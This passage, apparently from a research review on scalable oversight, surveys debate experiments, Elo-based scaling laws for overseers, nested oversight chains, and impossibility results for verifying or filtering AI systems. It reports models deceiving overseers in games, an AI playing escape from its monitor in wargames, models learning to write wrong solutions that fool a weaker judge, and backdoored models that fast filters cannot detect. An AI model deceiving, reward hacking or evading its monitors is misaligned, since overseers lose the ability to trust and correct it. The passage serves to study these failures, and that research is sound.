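| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

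The two small changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, so it is the clearest case of a judge benefiting from help with answers it couldn't have found.

Debate helped when two conditions held: the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was without a critic, and the judge tested the critic's objections. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the cases that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, because the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The two conditions are still a hypothesis, because they rest on only five pairs of models.

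In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to recognise correct solutions. This is useful if the critic is honest, and nobody had told these critics to mislead. A dishonest critic would be a harder test, although the judge could still check a proposed counterexample by running a program on it.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. Rebuttals may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debates in which one model answered, another criticised the answer, and the first model sometimes replied. The reply made a weakened judge's verdicts more reliable during training and improved the trained model's accuracy, but it had no advantage with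 the ordinary judge.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the first choice shows how well each judge did alone. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

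After debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is not a significant change. The gain from debate is encouraging, but people started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only 7.6 percentage points above it.

Carro and colleagues also tested people on a different question about the same topic after the debate. They say the benefit carried over, because accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

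The results for weaker language models were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%. The fall could be due to chance, but in most settings the models didn't improve the way people did. The models had much less room to improve than the people because they already answered most questions correctly.

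*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges when the evidence stays the same. Models debated who was guilty in four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. Across all the devices, using one moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

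The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single device had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six language models and had not backfired with any of them. Ordinary rhetoric may therefore have a smaller effect, but a debater trained to win would have a similar incentive to keep the rhetoric that works.

### Where theory and experiment part

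The theorems assume that the judge gets the last step right. In the graph test, the verifier compares one answer with a coin toss, so eloquence cannot change the result. A judge in an experiment has to decide which argument is better, and a persuasive debater may be able to influence that decision. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training debaters with a weaker judge improved their accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

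In theory, debate works because many turns narrow the dispute until a weak judge can settle it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, however, almost all the benefit came from the first objection. This may be because the problems were small enough for a judge to check an objection directly, or because nobody had trained the models to narrow a dispute. A debate about a year of purchases, with thousands of relevant facts, would better test whether later turns help.

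Repetition is also much less reliable with real judges. Each round of the graph test uses a new coin toss, so a lying prover's chance of passing halves each time. A judge who accepts a false answer because of a misconception may make the same mistake after hearing the debate again, and adding judges who share the misconception won't help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of people who cast weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy. Panels of language models did not become significantly more accurate after a debate, even with more judges.

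## How oversight fares as the capability gap widens

A fallible overseer will sometimes approve a false answer or miss an attempt to deceive it, and this probably happens more often when the other system is much stronger. Research on AI control studies how a trusted but weaker model can limit the harm that an untrusted, stronger one could do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify the weaker model's chances of success. In the study, 14 language models played four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. The paper then extrapolates the results to capability gaps wider than any tested.

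### A rating for each role

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another, and Engels and colleagues use the same formula. If O is the overseer's rating at a game and S is the rating of the model it oversees, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. Its chance of winning falls to 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9.1% at 400 points, and 1% at 800. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

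Engels and colleagues give each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the model being overseen, because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. They measure general ability by each model's Arena rating, which comes from users' votes. If two models are 400 Arena points apart, users should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

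### Why skill at a task levels off

A 400-point gap in general ability need not be a 400-point gap at a particular task. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a task depends on general ability g in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, skill is flat, because the model can't do the task at all. A toddler who becomes a little cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises by α points for each point of general ability.
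- Above g₂, skill is flat again, because the model already does the task as well as possible. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

If α is 0.5 for both roles and the two roles are otherwise equally hard, a 400-point general gap becomes a 200-point task gap. The overseer then wins 24% of the time instead of 9.1%.

The researchers tested the idea on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can make the two moves total 5. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game, then had the programs play each other. The models' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy, although some weaker models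 didn't fit this pattern.

Once both players know the winning strategy, whoever goes first wins, so a superintelligence that went second would lose to a schoolchild who started with 1. The stronger side loses its advantage on any task that both sides already perform as well as possible, although one role may still be easier. The program that adds up the weights on each lorry already does its task as well as possible, so the ordering model can't get an overloaded lorry past it by becoming more intelligent.

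### The four games

| Game | The overseer succeeds if | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen model's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the right answer | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers vote out the one player who is secretly against them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Hidden code faults | The overseer flags the altered program, or the fault doesn't work | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
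| Wargames | A narrator decides that the AI has not escaped | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The estimates in the last column assume that neither side's skill levels off and allow for intermediate overseers wherever these would improve the result.

Debate has the highest figure, but at 51.7% it is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. The debaters' skill did not rise with general ability, probably because a stronger model also argues more persuasively for the right answer. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth the judges hardly improved either. Each set had only 20 questions. The 51.7% should not be taken as an estimate for debate in general, because Elasky and colleagues found that some weak judges gained about 14 points or more from debate.

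In Mafia, one player is secretly against the villagers and kills one of them each night. Each day, all the surviving players vote on whom to remove. The villagers lose when only one of them is left. If they drew lots to decide whom to remove, they would win 37.5% of games when the first vote came before the first killing, and 46.7% when it came after. Engels and colleagues seem to be wrong about Mafia, then, when they write that random players almost never win the games other than debate. The estimated win rate of 13.5% is therefore worse than chance. A persuasive opponent could cause this by turning villagers against each other, but villagers who knew they were outmatched could draw lots instead.

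To hide a fault, a model altered a working program so that it gave a wrong answer on one particular input but still passed its original tests. The overseer read the program five times and gave a majority verdict. Stronger models did better only because more of their faults worked; the overseer was no more likely to miss a working fault from a stronger model. Even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10.0% depends on a trend continuing well beyond the results. Once a model's faults almost always work, it can't improve any further in this way, so the estimate may be too pessimistic. On the other hand, many of these faults would have been obvious to a person, and faults in real software can be spread over several files.

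The wargames were set at a fictional AI company, with one model playing an AI trying to escape and another playing its monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and judged after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models did not escape much more often, so the low estimate of 9.4% probably reflects the difficulty of the monitor's role more than the size of the capability gap. The game also tests how well a model describes an escape, which is very different from carrying one out.

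The size of the capability gap is not enough to predict the result when skill rises at different rates in the two roles. Suppose an overseer gains one point of skill for each point of general ability, and the model it oversees gains half a point. If both models improve by 400 points in general ability, the general gap stays the same, but the overseer gains 200 points of skill relative to its opponent. An overseer that used to win half the time would then win 76% of the time. If the two rates were swapped, as in the hidden-fault game, it would win only 24%. Oversight could therefore get easier in one kind of work and harder in another, even if a developer keeps the gap between its overseer and its newest model constant.

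### Letting each overseen model oversee the next

An overseer too weak for its target might still be able to oversee a model only slightly stronger than itself. If the overseer succeeds, that model can oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and assume that it succeeds only if every step succeeds.

Suppose the target is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead at the task, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. A target with the same general ability as the overseer would be 500 points weaker at the task, and so 200 points behind the overseer. The overseer therefore wins 76% of the time when the two models have equal general ability.

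If the developer splits the 500-point increase in capability into n equal steps, each model is 500/n points stronger than its overseer, and the overseer's deficit at the task is 500/n − 200 points.

| Steps | Overseer's deficit at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
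| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |

Adding a second step helps because it cuts the deficit by 250 points. This nearly triples the overseer's chance at each step, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. A third step cuts the deficit by only another 83 points, which isn't enough to make up for the extra chance to fail. The chance of success at each step stays below 76% however small the steps are, so a long chain almost always fails. A ten-step chain succeeds only 3% of the time.

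Nested oversight reduces a small risk much more effectively than a large one. If the overseer in this example were 1,000 points ahead of the target at the task, a single step would fail 0.32% of the time and a chain of three steps 0.14%. For games this easy, Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400, which is about 2.9 here. If the overseer has no advantage over a model of equal ability, a single step is always best. For example, when the general gap and the task gap are both 500 points, one step succeeds 5.3% of the time and two steps succeed 3.7% of the time.

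A wider gap in general ability can make nested oversight easier if the gap at the task stays the same. If the target were 1,000 points ahead in general ability but still only 300 points ahead at the task, a chain of six steps would succeed 76% of the time. Each step would be easy because such a task strongly favours the overseer, which would be 700 points ahead of a target of equal general ability.

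For debate, Mafia and the wargames, the best number of steps increases as the gap widens. For hidden code faults, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best again at wider gaps because the models' skill at producing faults rises much faster than the overseers' skill at finding them.

The calculation assumes that success at a step makes the overseen model a trustworthy overseer, but none of the four games tests this. For example, a villager who catches the Mafia player has not made that player honest. An actual chain would need some way, perhaps training, to use a successful check to produce a model that checks the next one faithfully, and this could fail in ways that the games don't measure.

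### Small failure rates over many rounds

Even a reliable overseer will eventually fail if it has to succeed often enough. If each round fails with probability p, rounds are independent, and one failure loses control permanently, the chance of still having control after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If oversight fails in 1% of rounds and there is one round a week, the chance of keeping control is 59% after a year and about 0.5% after ten years. Engels and colleagues suggest describing such a system by its half-life, the time until the chance of still having control falls to 50%, which is 69 weeks in this example. Either cutting the failure rate to 0.1% or running one round every ten weeks extends the half-life to about 13 years. Developers can therefore make a system safer by reducing how often a failure could be disastrous, even if they can't improve the overseer.

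For comparison, the researchers cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Oversight done in weekly rounds would have to fail less than once in 520,000 rounds to match that rate. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, a developer would need about 1.6 million test rounds without a failure.

The failure rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the overseer starts with a 1% failure rate, and each year the model it oversees gains 100 more Elo points at the task than the overseer. The failure rate would then rise to 1.8% after one year and 9.2% after four.

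But failures may not be independent, and the half-life can then understate how long control lasts. If one overseer in 100 has a flaw that lets every attempt through, and the other 99 never fail, the average failure rate in the first round is still 1%. A developer who keeps control through the first round has one of the 99 that never fail, and will still have control after 1,000 rounds.

### Models that make the same mistakes

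Nested oversight also assumes that its steps succeed or fail independently, but there is good evidence that different models' errors are related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions with known outcomes. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy.

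The effect on oversight depends on how a developer combines the overseers. Suppose three overseers check the same program and each misses a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, all three miss it 20% of the time, because the second and third overseers catch nothing that the first missed.

A chain is different, because every step has to succeed. In the three-step example, each step succeeds 54.8% of the time, so the chain succeeds 16.4% of the time if the steps are independent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 54.8% of the time. Related errors could therefore make the published estimates for chains too low. However, this reasoning takes the success rate at each step as given, and an overseer that shares the overseen model's blind spots may also do worse at each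 step than expected from its rating. The later steps of a chain involve the most capable models, whose mistakes are the most alike.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The experiments ended in April 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the four games with models released since. Several later experiments do test parts of the theory.

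Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. Users vote for the answer they prefer, so a pleasant style can raise a model's rating. Engels and colleagues suggest this may explain why some weaker models didn't fit the pattern in the game of counting to 21.

Skill at oversight did not consistently rise with general ability in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), in which ten models played 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia. In each game, a detective knew who the Mafia player was and tried to convince a villager, while the Mafia player denied it. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and ranked behind much smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B. These results conflict with the common assumption that more capable models are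 better overseers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, assumes that a judge's accuracy always increases with its capability.

Costa and Vicente also fitted a formula with three separate skills:

logit(Mafia player wins) = v × (m − d),

where m is the Mafia player's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v the villager's skill at telling them apart. If the detective's skill exceeds the Mafia player's by 1, the Mafia player wins 27% of games when v is 1, 12% when v is 2, and 50% when v is 0. A detective with the truth is useless to a villager who can't recognise it. The formula predicted results for combinations of models that the researchers had left out when fitting it, with an error 76.6% smaller than if it had always predicted 50%.

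Some models also failed to use the information they had. In 69.9% of the games it played as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. General ability is too coarse a measure to predict failures like these, so a developer would do better to measure how well an overseer does its specific job.

These ratings don't apply directly to people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that when models play only each other, their ratings are relative to other models and can't be compared with human ability. If a person replaced the monitor in the wargames, we could infer little about that person's chances from the 9.4% estimate.

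### Deception that a model has learned

In all four games, the overseen models were only prompted to play their roles. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to act against their overseers, but they could not fine-tune many of the models because they were proprietary. Like the Go attackers, these models might have become much better with practice.

A low rating as a deceiver could mean that a model is bad at deceiving or that it tends not to try. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play the wargames, and the researchers left it out of them. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one informed model could mislead the others, the share of runs with deceptive behaviour ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

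*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model that learned to exploit its overseer's mistakes. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematical problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions. The weaker model could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and its weights stayed fixed. As training went on, the weaker model accepted more solutions, but its verdicts became less accurate and the trained model's accuracy fell. Nobody had instructed the trained model to deceive, but it learned to write wrong solutions that looked right because these earned rewards.

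Weakening the judge further made this happen faster, which fits the idea that oversight gets harder as the gap widens. But adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic also needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

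In the same project, researchers prompted models to behave badly and then trained them as before. The training rewards largely overrode the prompts, and accuracy still rose. Prompted models may therefore be a poor guide to how trained ones behave, and could mislead in either direction.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested overseers on models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematical tasks. Larger overseers caught more cheating, but stronger models were harder to catch, apparently because their written reasoning was better. An overseer with 72 billion weights did little better than one with 14 billion. If gains from a larger overseer shrink like this while the overseen models keep improving, larger overseers will not be enough.

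A very limited overseer can be enough when the model cooperates. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated an agent crossing a grid with patches of lava. The overseer had no information about the agent's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava and reached its goal without touching any. But the overseer could intervene only when the agent asked, so this setup would not stop an agent that avoided oversight.

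### The gap or the overseer's own ability

A weak overseer might fail because the model it oversees is much stronger, or simply because it is bad at overseeing. The two explanations call for different remedies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate them by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on school math problems. A judge that saw the solution but not the correct answer set the reward, and Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge.

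In every combination where Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate, that rate rose during training, but the trained models' accuracy did not detectably improve. With the weakest judge from the Qwen2.5 family, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement, but the smaller model still did not clearly improve.

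In two comparisons by Wang, the judge with the larger size lead over its model held out for less time, which suggests that the gap is not what matters. In the first, a judge about six times as large as its model took about 26 training steps to start accepting half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. A judge about five times as large as a different model took about 90 steps, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second comparison gave a similar result.

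The judge's initial skill also predicted how badly the model eventually fooled it, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The correlation with the capability gap was −0.30, which could easily be chance. But 12 combinations are too few to rule out either explanation. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about much weaker judges.

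*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) also found that general ability explained little about how well models caught an assistant's mistakes. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were asked to notice when an assistant gave a user someone else's personal details. In the easiest version, the wrong detail was also of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9% (guessing would give 50%). Xu found no relation between the models' general ability and how far they fell short, although with nine models only a strong relation would have shown up.

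In a further test, telling the models to check whether the detail was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. They had been able to do this check but had not done it unprompted. When the wrong detail was just as plausible as the right one, no instruction helped, because nothing in the conversation distinguished the two. Models reached 90.0% when they had a second run of the same request, with other people's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. Models that only imagined the second run stayed at 50.4%.

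In *FormalJudge* (2026), language models that judged whether an agent had been deceptive were less accurate when the agent was larger, much as the Elo model would predict. But accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size when the judge only had to pick out individual facts from the agent's record and a separate logic program worked out what followed from them. This held even when a judge with 7 billion weights checked an agent with 72 billion. A small model may already pick out facts almost as well as is possible, so a stronger agent gains little from its extra ability, as long as the relevant facts appear in its record.

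## What a weaker overseer cannot guarantee

Passing most tests doesn't give an overseer a guarantee, because a guarantee must hold in every case it covers, including untested ones. Some questions about programs are undecidable, which means no program can answer them correctly in every case. An overseer may also lack the computing power to answer a question in time, or the observations to answer it at all. Only the lack of computing power is a special problem for weaker overseers. Undecidability would limit a superintelligent overseer too, and even that overseer couldn't tell which of two answers was right if the evidence fit both equally well.

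### Questions that no program can always answer

Suppose the ordering model writes small programs that place orders automatically. The firm wants a checker that reads each program and determines whether it will ever order more than 500 cartons. No checker can do this correctly for every program.

The reason is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. G then runs forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G receives its own text, D's answer is wrong either way.

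A checker that could always tell whether a program will place a large order would solve the halting problem. For any program T, the firm could write a new program that runs T, blocks any orders T tries to place, and orders 501 cartons if T stops. The new program would place a large order only if T stops, so the firm could use the checker to find out whether T stops.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Never buying from Brook is one example, because a program that silently runs forever never buys from Brook, while some program Q does. A third program could run T silently and then run Q if T stops. It would buy from Brook exactly when T stops, so a general test for the property would also solve the halting problem.

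Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. A checker can easily decide, for example, whether a program's text has fewer than 100 lines. The firm can also still prevent large orders. The short program that rejects every order above 500 cartons checks each order when it arrives, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

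### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same proof but replace the large order with an operation that harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. Predicting harm then requires solving the halting problem, so no algorithm can contain every such machine in every situation.

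Switching the machine off prevents all the harm it could do, but doesn't count as containment under the words "and lets it act otherwise", because it also prevents harmless actions. The theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful runs from harmless ones. An overseer might still be able to block every harmful run if it also blocks some harmless ones.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, and researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

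This reply is incomplete because a single program can raise the whole problem. If a machine runs whatever program it finds in its input, predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting the behaviour of every program. CSER therefore adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. It would also be enough to keep those programs away from anything they could use to do harm. For example, a computer that can run any program can't order cartons if it has no connection to the firm's accounts.

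Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate very small, though not zero. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

Another impossibility claim is less well supported by its theorem. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. But the statement it shows to be unprovable is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a given number of bits. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about the length of such programs.

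### What evidence can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must back every verdict with evidence a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper may read a program's code and run the program for any length of time.

| Rule for the program | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
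|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If the forbidden operation is ordering more than 500 cartons, one such order in the record proves a violation, but a million steps without one don't prove that the next step will comply. Even very simple machines can run for a long time before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with five internal states that takes 47,176,870 steps. The rule about answering requests is even harder to check, because a program that hasn't answered yet may answer at the next step, and one that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next.

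Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

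A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. Adding rules can't make a sound rulebook certify every safe program. For any sound rulebook, there is a program that performs the forbidden operation if the rulebook certifies the program, and otherwise does nothing. The rulebook can't certify this program without being unsound, so the program does nothing and is safe. The program has to contain a copy of the rulebook's checker, which makes it slightly longer than the checker. Every sound rulebook therefore fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, including at least one of about its own size.

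A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit and see what it does. But the gatekeeper can't always get the answer faster by reading the code. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act before the time limit, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take roughly the whole time limit on some of them.

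Similar reasoning gives a limit that does depend on the overseer's size. To be right about every program that uses up to a certain amount of memory, a checker needs about that much memory itself, minus an amount that depends on the length of its own code. Tossing coins doesn't help here, though it helped the weak verifiers of interactive proofs. If a coin-tossing checker were right about each program at least two-thirds of the time, someone could use it to build a checker that was always right and needed no coins.

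But these limits apply only to a gatekeeper that has to give a correct verdict on every program. A small, fast checker can avoid mistakes by giving no verdict on the difficult ones.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Even if a firm has verified the current version, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified as safe permanently. Adding a supervisor wouldn't solve the problem, on this view, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

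This assumes that the supervisor has to verify everything a general AI might do. The program that rejects large orders doesn't have to, so its limit still holds if the ordering model rewrites everything else. Gumbau Mezquita discusses several kinds of containment and treats each as a sacrifice: the system gives up some freedom to change, verification takes longer, or the guarantee becomes approximate. For the firm, though, preventing the ordering model from rewriting one short program may be a very small sacrifice.

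### Running only programs that pass

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Rice's theorem that developers can't verify arbitrary AI systems after building them, so they should build systems out of parts with proven properties. In one proposed design, every run stops after a fixed number of steps. A judge function then checks the output and replaces it with a safe default if it fails the check.

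Safety can remain undecidable even if every run stops. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and places a large order if T has stopped by then. This program stops for every n, but whether it ever places a large order depends on whether T ever stops. The inputs also need a maximum length, so that a checker could in principle try them all. Even then, a language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to try.

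Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as it appears. This makes the system slower, and less accurate whenever the default replaces a useful answer. They also acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main difficulty in practice. The program that checks for orders above 500 cartons is easy to write, but one that detects every unwise order would have to be very good at ordering.

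The firm will also refuse some safe programs. The Linux operating system accepts this for small extensions to its core, and runs only those that its verifier can prove safe. Pérez-Acle measured the loss in very simple models of programs, using a rule that accepted only those containing no forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A second rule, for keeping a secret, accepted only models that never published anything. It let through 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Both rules are deliberately crude, and a better checker would accept more.

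Counting refused programs can also exaggerate the loss. A safe program never reaches the forbidden operation, so deleting that operation doesn't change what the program does. The Goldbach program would pass the check immediately if its last line were deleted. A capable ordering model could rewrite many refused programs this way, or attach a proof for the checker to verify.

It is harder to prevent harm without blocking useful work when the same operation is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. The firm can't delete the instruction to order cartons, and a limit of 500 cartons will block a sensible order for 600 before Christmas.

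Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted programs would be useless against problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They don't prove this, and the restriction doesn't have to apply to the whole system. The ordering model could reason in ways nobody has verified, as long as only programs that passed the checker could place orders.

### Filters that compute less than the model

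The size of the capability gap matters more directly in a theorem from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The overseer in this theorem is a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to an untrusted model.

The filter can learn from real data, and during training it can query the model with any prompt. Once in use, it doesn't have full access to the model's weights or design. It has to let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything, and it has to run much faster than the model. The theorem also requires the innocent prompts to be varied.

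Under these conditions, for any source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs, and no filter of the permitted kind can tell those prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing.

The proof assumes that a certain time-lock puzzle is secure. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many processors in parallel. Cryptographers have known this one since 1996 and have good reason to trust it, but nobody has proved that it has no shortcut, and quantum algorithms could break it.

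"Much faster" is a demanding condition: the formal theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps that sets the model's running time and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always takes a tenth of the model's time, although developers might reasonably call it a weaker overseer.

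Ball and colleagues also prove results for more powerful filters, but each needs a different assumption or setting.

| What the filter reads | Filters covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | The time-lock puzzle is secure |
| Prompts, when the model and a malicious user share a secret | All that run in polynomial time | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
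| Prompts, when the model has a public encryption key | All that run in polynomial time | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Prompts and outputs | All that run in polynomial time, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

None of these results holds for every model. The first theorem shows that any ordinary model has an altered version that a fast filter can't protect. On innocent prompts, the altered version almost always behaves exactly like the original. A firm that bought a model from an untrusted developer therefore couldn't tell from ordinary use which version it had. If the firm had trained the model itself, the theorem would give it little reason to expect this weakness.

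Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the altered model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on programs running on Ethereum.

The theorem about outputs is more contrived because its proof also relies on a specially chosen definition of harmful outputs. It shows that there is some possible kind of harm no efficient filter could detect, but not that the harms people worry about are of that kind. A filter can easily spot an order for 501 cartons, but it might miss the harm in Ball and colleagues' example, a complex plan to cut a business's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain customers.

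### Can judgment be a separate part?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use "Scientist AIs", which would explain the world without pursuing goals, as guardrails for more powerful agents. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent.

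Given these theorems, a firm that doesn't trust its model and can't examine its weights shouldn't expect a fast filter on unrestricted text to guarantee that no harmful prompt gets through. But a weak component can still limit the model's permissions, check a proof, or accept only a small set of inputs.

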